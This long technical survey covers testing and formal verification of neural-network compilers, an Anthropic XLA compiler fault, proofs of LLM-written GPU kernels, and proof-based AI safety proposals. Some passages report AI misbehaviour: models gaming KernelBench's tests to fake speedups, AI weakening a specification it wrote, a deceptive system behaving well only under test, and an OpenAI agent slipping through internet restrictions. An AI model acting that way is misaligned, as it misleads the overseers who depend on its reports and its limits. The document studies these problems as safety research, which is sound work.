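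The altered program is an example of negative testing, in which someone deliberately breaks a program and confirms that its proof fails. The same test could expose a theorem reduced to "True", like those that Wang and colleagues found in their port of CompCert, because its proof would still succeed after any change to the compiler. A set of testing tools built for the study focuses on the boundary between proved and unproved code and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three systems, all prototypes, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere.

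### Fuzzing compilers for neural networks

Most neural-network compilers have no correctness proof, so developers depend on tests. In 2021, Qingchao Shen and colleagues studied 603 bugs in TVM, Glow and nGraph, three of these compilers. Nearly a fifth of the bugs concerned data types, especially those of tensors. For instance, a compiler might mishandle a conversion from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers. The team then built a simple fuzzer, a program that generates many random or altered tests, and it found eight bugs that TVM's own tests had missed.

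NNSmith, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues published in 2023, tests these compilers on randomly generated networks, roughly as Csmith tests C compilers on random programs. Most random combinations of tensor operations are invalid because the shapes don't fit. For example, a 2 × 3 matrix can be multiplied by a 3 × 4 matrix, but not by a 4 × 3 one. NNSmith expresses each operation's requirements as constraints and uses an SMT solver to choose sizes that satisfy them. It then compares the compiled network's outputs with those of a reference version. It found 72 new bugs in TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, of which developers had confirmed 58 and fixed 51 when the paper appeared.

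More recent fuzzers target particular parts of a compiler. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) presents OATest, which generates networks meant to trigger specific optimisations. In two weeks, OATest found 56 new bugs, 40 in TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime. Developers confirmed 42, of which 33 were in optimisations. Five of the 33 involved more than one optimisation, so testing each optimisation separately could have missed them.

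Known bugs can make new ones harder to find. If an unfixed bug breaks 5% of random networks, 100,000 tests produce about 5,000 failures with the same cause, and a rarer bug may be hidden among them. Yang and colleagues relied on developers to fix the common bugs quickly. The fuzzer in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) instead rejects networks that match the pattern of a known bug. The bugs it found include six in which TorchInductor, part of PyTorch's compiler, produced wrong code. Developers confirmed four of these, fixed another and marked the last as "not planned".

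A testing campaign locates faults and gives a lower bound on their number, but it can't show how many remain because it only finds those its tests can trigger. Bug counts are also a poor way to rank compilers. OATest found more bugs in TVM than in ONNX Runtime, but that may be because its tests suit TVM better.

### Telling a bug from rounding

Because Csmith's programs use only integers, any difference between two checksums points to a bug. Two correct versions of a neural network can give slightly different outputs because they round differently, so a fuzzer has to decide how large a difference to allow. A common test accepts an output y if it is close enough to the reference output r:

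|y − r| ≤ a + b|r|

Here a is an absolute tolerance, which matters most when r is near zero, and b is a relative tolerance. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, a reference output of 200 allows a difference of 2.001. If the compiler omitted a bias of 1, the output would be 199 and the test would pass.

Tighter tolerances would catch this bug but raise more false alarms, since regrouping a sum can change the result by more than the tolerance. Rounding down to a whole number also magnifies small errors, since 2.9999998 becomes 2 and 3.0000002 becomes 3. A person then has to check whether the compiler was allowed to make the change.

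NaN outputs can hide compiler bugs. If both versions of a network return NaN, they appear to agree even if the compiler made mistakes earlier in the network. NNSmith therefore uses gradients to search for inputs that keep every intermediate value finite.

A more precise reference can help testers decide whether a difference is a bug. Suppose the original network returns 0.50001 and the compiled one returns 0.50004. If the original network returns 0.500039 when run in 64-bit arithmetic, the compiled version is more accurate, and the difference is probably not a bug. Testers could also use a proved bound on the rounding error, like those RealCake produces, to tell which differences rounding can explain. But such bounds are hard to obtain for whole networks, so testers usually have to set tolerances by judgement.

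### A compiler fault at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers worsened some answers from its Claude language models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces one of the faults to XLA:TPU, the version of the XLA compiler for Google's TPU chips.

To write the next token, the servers calculate a probability for every possible token, keep the most likely ones and choose among them at random. In December 2024, engineers noticed that servers running on TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.

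The cause was mixed precision. The models calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format, but XLA could convert some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two steps could therefore compute different values for the same highest probability. Suppose one step computes it as 0.301 in 32 bits, and another keeps only tokens whose probability is at least 0.301. If the second step uses the bf16 value, which rounds to 0.30078, it discards the most likely token.

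In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and removed the workaround as no longer necessary. This exposed a different bug, which the workaround had hidden for months, in approximate top-k. This operation finds the most likely tokens quickly and should only make mistakes about unlikely ones. After compilation by XLA, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

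The fault was hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on which operations ran before or after, or on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Complaints from users led engineers to investigate. Anthropic explains that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the evaluations were noisy. For example, if a fault turns 0.5% of answers from right to wrong, a model that normally scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions loses half a point on average, but chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 points. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. The three faults overlapped, so reports from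 different users seemed to contradict one another.

Engineers undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. Also on 12 September, Anthropic announced on a status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. The engineers used small-scale differential testing, reducing the compiler bug to a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. Anthropic then switched to a slightly less efficient, exact top-k operation and began to develop more sensitive evaluations to run continuously on its live systems.

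### Which proofs could have caught it

A proof over exact real numbers would not have revealed the December fault, because the two steps always agree on the highest probability when there is no rounding. Nor would a proof that XLA follows its own rules. Anthropic later concluded that XLA had behaved as intended, because a setting that allows extra precision is on by default. Ruling out the fault would require a proof that the sampling code keeps the most likely token whichever precision XLA uses. The semantics of Icing, the language that lets a compiler relax floating-point arithmetic, would suit such a proof.

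The top-k fault was a compiler bug, so a correctness proof for all of XLA:TPU, or a check of each compilation down to machine code, should have caught it. Such a proof would cover every batch size, including those that triggered the bug. But TensorRight's proofs cover only rewrite rules, and the validators for tensor programs check earlier stages of compilation. Someone would also have to specify how inaccurate an approximate operation may be, for example by requiring that its result always include the most likely token.

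Programmers could check this last requirement every time the operation runs, much as CompCert checks the result of its unproved register allocation. With 100,000 possible tokens, finding the highest probability takes 99,999 comparisons. If the most likely token is missing from the result, the program can use the exact method instead. The check would have to use the same precision as the operation, or it could repeat the December fault. XLA would also have to compile the check correctly.

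The other two faults were not compiler bugs, so even a fully verified XLA would not have prevented them. One was a server misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions. The other sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

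## GPU kernels written by language models: tests and proofs compared

Companies spend so much on running GPU kernels that even a modest gain in speed can save a lot of money. Experts write the fastest kernels by hand for a specific kind of chip, and this work lags behind the hardware. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) cites a benchmark in which NVIDIA trained a large language model on the same 512 GPUs as a year before and got 27% more performance from software changes alone. Language models can now write kernels faster than experts can review them, so developers need an automatic way to tell which are correct.

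### The usual test

*KernelBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write faster replacements for pieces of a network written in PyTorch. When the benchmark appeared, the models' kernels were faster than PyTorch in fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

According to *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026), KernelBench and similar benchmarks run a kernel on a few random inputs, typically five, all of one fixed shape. They accept the kernel as correct if every output is close to PyTorch's, with the absolute and relative tolerances both set to 0.01.

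These tolerances can be far too loose. Suppose a kernel is meant to compute the softmax of 16,384 random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The outputs add up to 1, and the largest is usually about 0.002, so a kernel that returned 0 everywhere would pass.

Random inputs also miss special values. Suppose a kernel computes ReLU as "x if x > 0, otherwise 0". When x is NaN, the comparison is false, so the kernel returns 0, whereas PyTorch returns NaN. The kernel still passes because the random inputs contain no NaN. Engineers rely on NaN to notice that a calculation has gone wrong, and this kernel would hide the error.

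Models rewarded for passing tests can also learn to exploit the tests. In 2025, Lange and colleagues found kernels that exploited KernelBench's testing code to show false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Excluding the affected tasks cut one reported overall speedup from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) uses stricter correctness checks and a faster baseline, in which PyTorch is allowed to use TF32, a lower-precision format that speeds up matrix multiplication. GPT-5.5's overall speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower overall than PyTorch's. None of the seven models tested wrote kernels that were faster than PyTorch's on average at any difficulty level. Because the checks and the baseline changed together, the drop does not show how many kernels were wrong.

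### An audit of accepted kernels

Shah and Shrestha measured correctness directly. They took 2,638 kernels from a public collection of model-written Triton code and compared each with the PyTorch module it was meant to replace. Ten kinds of test applied to these kernels. Here are five of them:

| Requirement | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinities in the input have the same effect as in PyTorch | 868 | 34.2% |
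| Values are right on varied inputs, including extreme ones | 608 | 23.6% |
| The kernel also works on other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Sums of 16-bit numbers keep a 32-bit running total | 352 | 13.8% |
| Five runs give identical bits | 126 | 4.9% |

62.1% of the kernels broke at least one requirement, and 39.5% failed a check that involves no tolerance. For example, one matrix multiplication reused the same output array on every call, so calling it on x₁ and then on x₂ silently replaced the first result with the second. The kernel's recorded speedup of 4.04 came from this fault.

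Without the test on NaN and infinite inputs, the 39.5% share falls to 8.7%, and the share of kernels that broke any requirement falls to 42.9%. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs, but argue that a drop-in replacement has to behave like the original. Their argument is reasonable for training, where NaN is a warning sign. For a deployed model whose inputs are always finite, 8.7% is probably closer to the share of kernels with a serious fault of this kind.

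KernelBench's usual test accepted 1,487 kernels that the audit rejected, and rejected only 14 that the audit accepted. Shah and Shrestha traced 31 of the disputed cases by hand. They judged 16 kernels to be broken outright and eight to have errors that pass or fail depending on the tolerance. The other seven cases were out of scope.

The audit is a preprint by a machine-learning engineer and the chief technical officer of E3A Healthcare. They have published their code and the result for each kernel. The collection doesn't separately record which kernels were correct, so they counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speedup. Failure rates also vary between collections. In a second collection of 213 kernels written in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, 20.2% failed after Shah and Shrestha excluded failures of precision. Most of the failing kernels couldn't handle other input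 shapes, and only one returned wrong values.

### A bug that can pass every test

A GPU runs its threads in groups called blocks. The threads in a block share a small, fast memory and coordinate through barriers, which are instructions at which each thread waits for the others. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory cell with no barrier between the accesses and at least one thread writes to it. The result can then depend on which thread accesses the cell first.

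*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from matrix multiplication. A block of 32 threads copies a slice of each matrix into shared memory, multiplies the slices, and then copies the next slices into the same place. A barrier should make every thread finish multiplying before any thread starts the next copy. Suppose a kernel without this barrier multiplies the row 1, 2, 3, 4 by the column 5, 6, 7, 8 in slices of two. The correct results are 5 + 12 = 17 for the first slices and 21 + 32 = 53 for the second, or 70 in total. If a fast thread writes 4 and 8 over the 2 and 6 before a slow thread has read them, the slow thread gets 5 + 32 = 37 from the first slices, and 90 in total.

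A kernel can pass every test on one GPU, however many inputs the tester tries, because its threads always finish reading on that GPU before any of them starts to copy. But PTX, the assembly language for NVIDIA's GPUs, doesn't guarantee this order, so the same kernel could fail on another GPU. For example, according to *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited programming tutorial relies on a form of automatic synchronisation that NVIDIA removed after version 9.0 of CUDA.

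### Comparing two kernels

Driscoll and colleagues built VOLTA, which checks whether an optimised kernel computes the same function as a simpler reference kernel. It runs both with symbols in place of numbers, so each output is a formula in the inputs. For the softmax of two numbers, the first output of the simple kernel is

exp(x₀) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁))

The optimised kernel subtracts the larger number, M, to avoid overflow, and its first output is

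exp(x₀ − M) / (exp(x₀ − M) + exp(x₁ − M))

Multiplying each numerator by the other formula's denominator gives exp(2x₀ − M) + exp(x₀ + x₁ − M) both times, so the outputs are equal. Driscoll and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always decide identities of the form

p₁exp(h₁) + … + pₘexp(hₘ) = 0

where every p and h is a polynomial in the inputs.

Threads can run in a huge number of orders, but VOLTA tries only one. It runs each thread up to the next barrier and records which memory cells the thread reads and writes. If two threads conflict, it reports a race. Otherwise, a theorem guarantees that every other order would produce the same formulas. Driscoll and colleagues checked the central lemma in the proof assistant Agda.

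VOLTA requires the number of threads and the size of every array in advance. Given these, it decided every identity in its tests in less than three minutes, including those for convolutions, matrix multiplication and attention. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reference kernel is itself low-level code that could be wrong. They also note that the evaluation checked only the first pair of thread blocks, which is enough only if all the blocks behave alike.

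### Proofs written by language models

Other tools have a language model write the proof as well as the kernel. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs that requires annotations in the code. The annotations give each thread permissions for particular memory cells, and the permissions for one cell can add up to at most 1. A thread needs the full 1 to write but only a fraction to read, so no thread can read a cell while another may write to it. Writing these annotations takes expertise, so *ProofWright* has a language model do it. If the model divides the permissions wrongly, VerCors rejects the proof.

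ProofWright proved that 74% of the model-written kernels for KernelBench's easiest level had no data races or illegal memory accesses, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. For 14% of the tasks, it also proved, partly in Rocq, that the kernel computes what the PyTorch code specifies. Browne and colleagues note that a language model translates the kernel into Rocq and nothing verifies this translation, so a valid proof could be about the wrong program.

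One of ProofWright's examples is a sigmoid kernel written by GPT-4.1 that processes numbers in groups of four and handles up to three leftover numbers separately. Chatterjee and colleagues report that several blocks can write the same leftover outputs, and that unit tests missed this race because it occurs only when the input length isn't a multiple of four. But in the code they print, block 1 starts one block's width after the last full group, so it can reach a leftover number only if blocks have one or two threads. GPU blocks usually have at least 128. The race would therefore rarely occur in practice, but a proof covering every block size has to fail because of it.

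LARK, by Zhang and colleagues, reduces how much depends on the model. It includes a description in Lean of how a GPU executes each instruction, which people review once for each programming language. A fixed program reads the kernel into Lean and prints it back, and the result has to match the original text exactly. Lean then has to accept three proofs:

1. Between barriers, no thread writes to a cell that another thread uses.
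2. The kernel's long list of instructions is equivalent to a version that an AI agent has reorganised into loops and larger steps.
3. The reorganised version computes the same result as the PyTorch code.

The reorganisation makes the last proof easier, because the agent can reason about a loop once instead of at every instruction. If the agent makes a mistake in any of these steps, a proof fails. For example, if the barrier is missing from the matrix multiplication, the proof about races fails, and LARK reports two threads and the cell where they conflict.

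Using GLM 5.3, LARK verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels in PTX. The budget ran out before the other two proofs were finished. Using Claude Opus 5.5, it verified all five kernels that combine several operations, including attention. GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens for each kernel it verified, mostly by rereading the conversation so far. Zhang and colleagues also deliberately introduced 42 errors into verified kernels, and LARK accepted none of the altered versions.

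Zhang and colleagues then tried LARK on ten kernels they had adapted from open-source libraries, and it verified nine. For eight of the nine, the adaptations changed what the kernel does. One of the originals, for example, multiplies by weights stored in 4 bits, but the verified version uses 16-bit weights and leaves out the conversion. These proofs show that LARK can handle code of realistic complexity, but most of them don't apply to the kernels that the libraries ship.

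LARK rejected the tenth kernel, a softmax from the teaching project llm.c, because of a data race. Threads that have run past the end of a row read the row's last cell while another thread may be writing to it. The kernel discards the value they read, so its output is correct and tests that compare outputs cannot reveal the race. Zhang and colleagues changed one line to remove the race, and LARK verified the new version.

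### Proofs over 32-bit floats

VOLTA and LARK treat numbers as exact reals. Browne and colleagues instead prove that a kernel gives the same result as PyTorch in 32-bit floating point. A fixed program translates the PyTorch code into TorchLean's definitions, and another translates the CUDA kernel into Lean. VerCors separately checks for races and illegal memory accesses. Two models each had up to five attempts at 30 problems from KernelBench:

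| Proved | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result as PyTorch | 18 | 30 |
| No races or illegal memory accesses | 23 | 23 |
| Both | 11 | 22 |

Browne and colleagues ran each model only once, so they don't present this as a controlled comparison. Each model failed the safety check on seven problems, though not the same seven. The cause was often a missing annotation rather than a faulty kernel. In one case, Claude Opus 5 fixed the problem by stating the array sizes, without changing the code.

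The checks caught an error that no proof over the real numbers could reveal. Floating point, unlike the real numbers, has two zeros, +0 and −0, which count as equal in comparisons. Claude Opus 5 wrote ReLU as "0 if y < 0, otherwise y", which returns −0 when y is −0, whereas the reference returns +0. The difference rarely matters, but a program that later divides 1 by the result would get −∞ instead of +∞. The model corrected the kernel after the proof failed.

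Lean has no exact definition of how a GPU rounds the exponential function, so Browne and colleagues treat exp as an unknown function. A sigmoid kernel that computes 1/(1 + exp(−x)) passes because the specification applies the same unknown function to the same number. In another kernel, GPT-5.6 Terra used a faster, approximate exponential, and the proof failed because this counts as a different function. The theorem holds for any exp function, as long as PyTorch and the kernel use the same one when they run. That should be true on a single device, but a CPU and a GPU may round exp differently.

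This approach can also reject a correct kernel. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax kernel finds the largest number in each row with a CUDA function that ignores NaN, whereas the reference's maximum is NaN if any number in the row is NaN. Every output in such a row is NaN with either maximum, because exp(NaN) is NaN on a real machine and makes the sum NaN. A proof that treats exp as an unknown function can't use this fact, and the proof failed in all five attempts. Browne and colleagues call this a genuine discrepancy, although the NaN changes only the maximum and not the kernel's output relative to the reference.

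Requiring exact equality also rules out many optimisations that make kernels fast. The specification fixes the order of additions, so a kernel that splits a long sum among threads would normally fail. VOLTA's proof that the two softmax kernels are equal would also fail, since it uses exp(a)exp(b) = exp(a + b), which need not hold after rounding. Driscoll and colleagues note that optimised kernels almost never match their references bit for bit. Browne and colleagues say they are not trying to produce fast kernels. By contrast, LARK's verified PTX kernels were faster than torch.compile on 14 of 17 tasks, though at small problem sizes.

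### What each theorem leaves out

| Tool | What it proves | Numbers | Main parts left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | Same result as a reference kernel, no races or deadlocks | Exact reals | The reference kernel, VOLTA's own code |
| ProofWright | No races or illegal memory accesses; for some kernels, same result as PyTorch | Mostly reals and integers | VerCors, the model's translation into Rocq |
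| LARK | Same result as PyTorch, no races | Exact reals and unbounded integers | The definitions of the GPU and of PyTorch's operations |
| Browne and colleagues' method | Same result as PyTorch; separately, no races or illegal memory accesses | 32-bit floats, with exp unknown | The translation from CUDA, the SMT solvers |

A proof over the real numbers would not rule out many of the faults in Shah and Shrestha's audit. In real arithmetic, a ReLU kernel that turns NaN into 0 is correct, and so is a kernel that keeps a running total in 16 bits. VOLTA and LARK also prove results only for fixed array sizes, so a kernel they verify can still fail on other shapes. A proof about a single run of the kernel would not detect the reused output array. However, the audit's five repeated runs could easily fail to expose the missing barrier, which VOLTA and LARK are built to detect.

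LARK also does not check memory bounds, because its description of the GPU gives every kernel unlimited memory. Suppose a kernel writes the clothing classifier's ten scores correctly and then writes a stray 0 into the next cell, which in a real program may belong to another array. LARK's theorem can still hold, because it concerns only the ten scores. VerCors rules out this error if the annotations give the arrays' true sizes. In Browne and colleagues' method, the language model writes those annotations. It has instructions to assume as little as possible, but nothing enforces them.

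Browne and colleagues' proof of equality covers a sequential version of the kernel, which matches the parallel kernel only if there are no races. VerCors checks for races, but no theorem connects the two proofs, so users have to trust that the translation into a sequential program is right.

All four tools also depend on a description of what the program's instructions do. Zhang and colleagues test theirs by running each instruction on a real GPU with random inputs and comparing the results with the Lean definition. The tests showed that they had defined one instruction as eˣ when the GPU computes 2ˣ. With that definition, Lean would have accepted a proof that a kernel using this instruction alone computes eˣ. For x = 3, the GPU would return 8 instead of about 20.1.

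## Arguments for and against resting AI safety on proof

The proofs about GPU kernels depend on a description of the chip. A proof that an AI system won't harm anyone would also need a description of the people and things the system affects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems that come with such proofs, or with the strongest guarantee available. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

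- A world model describes mathematically what happens in the world as a result of the system's outputs.
- A safety specification states which of these results are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is correct.

For a robot that carries medicine along hospital corridors, the world model would describe how the robot and the people around it move. The specification might forbid the robot to touch anyone while it is moving. Without the world model, the specification could refer only to the robot's motor commands.

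Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough. Testers may miss a rare failure that an attacker later finds, and a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only there. They compare AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade and better theory later cut failures to under 0.4% per decade. This comparison supports theory more than it supports proof, since bridge engineers calculate loads and add a safety margin rather than prove that a bridge will stand.

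### How strong a guarantee

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim, that proof is the only path to guaranteed control over artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). They reason that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check its proofs. Under their plan, DNA synthesisers, drones and data-centre GPUs would not operate without a proof of safety.

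Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees that fall short of certainty. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof concise enough for people to read. Level 6 is a search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, so it gives no guarantee if the search stops after a week. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains unchecked. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and an ordinary proof is the case where this limit is zero. They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser, because it also allows an estimate that approaches a correct limit only as computation grows.

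Even a limit of zero holds only within the world model. Suppose that at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. If a proof covers n steps, the system should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. Reaching 99% would require an ε of about 0.00001. Nobody can prove what ε is for a hospital corridor, so engineers would have to estimate it from observations. That brings back some of the dependence on testing that the proposal is meant to reduce.

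### Modelling the world

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is accurate and open to inspection. They suggest that the world model instead list everything a person might do, without probabilities, and that the proof cover all of it. Suppose people in the corridor never move faster than 2 metres per second, and the robot needs 1.5 seconds and one metre to stop. A person can cover 3 metres in that time, so the robot is safe if it starts to brake whenever someone comes within 4 metres. This proof does not require predicting what each person will do. But if someone might run at 5 metres per second, the braking distance grows to 8.5 metres, and the robot may never get down a busy corridor.

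No similar limit applies to what readers might do with a chatbot's advice. If a model of readers' behaviour allowed for every possible reaction, no useful advice could be proved safe.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate under known conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. This is a good answer to Goertzel, but they concede a more serious gap. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure, because nobody can deduce them from the laws of physics.

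*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Biologists are far from having the measurements this would require. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a deliberately simple cell with about two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take days or years to do its damage. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that microbiology would need something like a thousand years of further progress. A verifier could avoid simulating a body by rejecting every sequence it can't show to be harmless, but so little is known that it would reject nearly everything.

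Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more generally, that an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so if AI is dangerous, accurate world models are possible. But the verifier needs a more complete model than the AI does, just as proving that a house is secure requires checking every window, while a burglar needs to know about only one that is unlocked.

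They add that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage, but an openly stated assumption can still be false, so they want engineers to monitor the running system for observations that contradict the model and switch to a backup controller when one appears. This helps if the contradiction appears before any harm occurs.

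### Specifying harm

Specifying what a network should output is already hard, and a safety specification must also describe which effects on people are acceptable. For example, the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is hard to specify because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a weaker rule, that the system must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Checking this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs.

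A measurable substitute for harm is also subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a hospital measures harm by counting complaints, the two may normally rise and fall together, but a system that plans ways to reduce complaints might make the complaint form hard to find. The better a system is at planning, the more exact its specification has to be.

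One reply is that a rule for a whole system can be simpler than rules for its parts. A specification for a self-driving car can forbid collisions without defining what a pedestrian looks like to the camera, although the proof then needs a model of how often the camera misses one. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them give different results. They point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the goal. Testing depends less on such a statement, because a tester can recognise a harmful answer without being able to define harm.

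### Finding the proof

Network verifiers can't yet handle anything like a large language model. The proposal allows checking each output instead of verifying the network. An untrusted AI system proposes an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and a small checker accepts or rejects it. CompCert handles register allocation in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, so people need not understand the AI system or the proof. But the system also has to act sensibly when no proof arrives in time. A car on a motorway can't just switch off, so it needs a trustworthy backup.

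Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks. AI would discover an algorithm, and other tools would turn it into ordinary code with a proof attached. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which an automatic tool studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it had learned. His team then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has an exact definition and a short algorithm, but people mostly train networks for tasks that have neither. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that developers who limited themselves to verified software would also be unable to compete with those building generally capable AI.

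### Proving the software around a network

A narrower proposal is to prove properties of the software and hardware around the network, or of code the network writes, but not of the network itself. Supporters of the broader proposal also want this, as an early step. Their examples include computers that nobody can log into without valid credentials, AI chips that work only in permitted places, and synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens.

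A proof that a DNA synthesiser never makes a sequence on a given list is about software and electronics, so it requires no prediction about disease. The list still has to be written carefully, because DNA can encode the same protein in many ways. A criminal could change GCT to GCC in a listed gene and get the same protein from a sequence that no longer matches. A specification can cover all these variants, but not a new pathogen that nobody has listed.

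All three components are easier to supply for a program. The world model may consist of the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. The specification can be a simple rule or an older program that the new one must match. Engineers also have experience with such proofs. In HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

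These guarantees also have limits. A proof that a system admits only users with valid credentials does not stop a thief with a stolen password. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to the hardware to address such attacks. This again requires a model of the physical world, though of a chip rather than a human body.

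AI systems that write proofs help the narrower proposal more. For ordinary software such as CompCert, the proof is often the largest part of the work, and AI agents have already written the proofs for CompCert's port to Lean. Proofs about DNA screening or a chatbot's advice mainly lack knowledge of the world and a definition of harm. More proof search would not supply the knowledge that comes from measurement, such as how cells behave.

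### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has moved from the broader proposal towards the narrower one. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began under David Dalrymple. Its plan in early 2024 was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

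In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA redirected the competition's £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

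Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. She judges in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

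ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, not because a proof failed, so none of this refutes the original idea. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools improve, but for now the broader proposal lacks much of the demonstration ARIA had planned.

Dalrymple also argues that AI systems will find proofs harder to game than tests, because a proof must cover every case. This is true if the specification is fixed, but an AI system that also writes the specification can weaken it, as happened in the CompCert port. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds tools to help people inspect them.

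### Safety cases and standards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers be able to use one to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case can include a formal proof but doesn't have to. One template, cited in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), uses an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks the skill to carry out cyberattacks. The natural evidence for such a claim is a test of the model's skills.

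In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a way to make safety cases for training new models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that it would be enough but thinks that carrying it out fully would be a large improvement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. It also describes training models in sandboxes with no live internet access, monitoring them, and having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out, which is adversarial testing rather than formal proof.

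Containment is the part of a safety case where a proof would fit most easily, because a sandbox is software. In September, one of OpenAI's agents used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. An attempt to prove that messages could leave only through approved channels should have failed while that gap existed, as long as the description of the network included the gap. Such a proof would not limit the harm an agent could do through the approved channels. OpenAI relies more on a model's alignment, its tendency to do what people intend, as the model gains wider access.

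According to Fink and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469 already recommend formal methods for learned components in high-risk systems. An assessor must still judge how much a proof is worth and whether the proved property is the one that matters. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks in safety systems, so it gives an assessor no guidance on proofs about them.

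Ammann points out that a regulator also needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in use. For a neural network, the developer would have to tie the certificate to the exact weights and to the program that runs them. If the weights are secret, the regulator would need a way to check the certificate without seeing them. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Ammann suggests that these and other cryptographic methods could help, but expects that adapting them will take further research.
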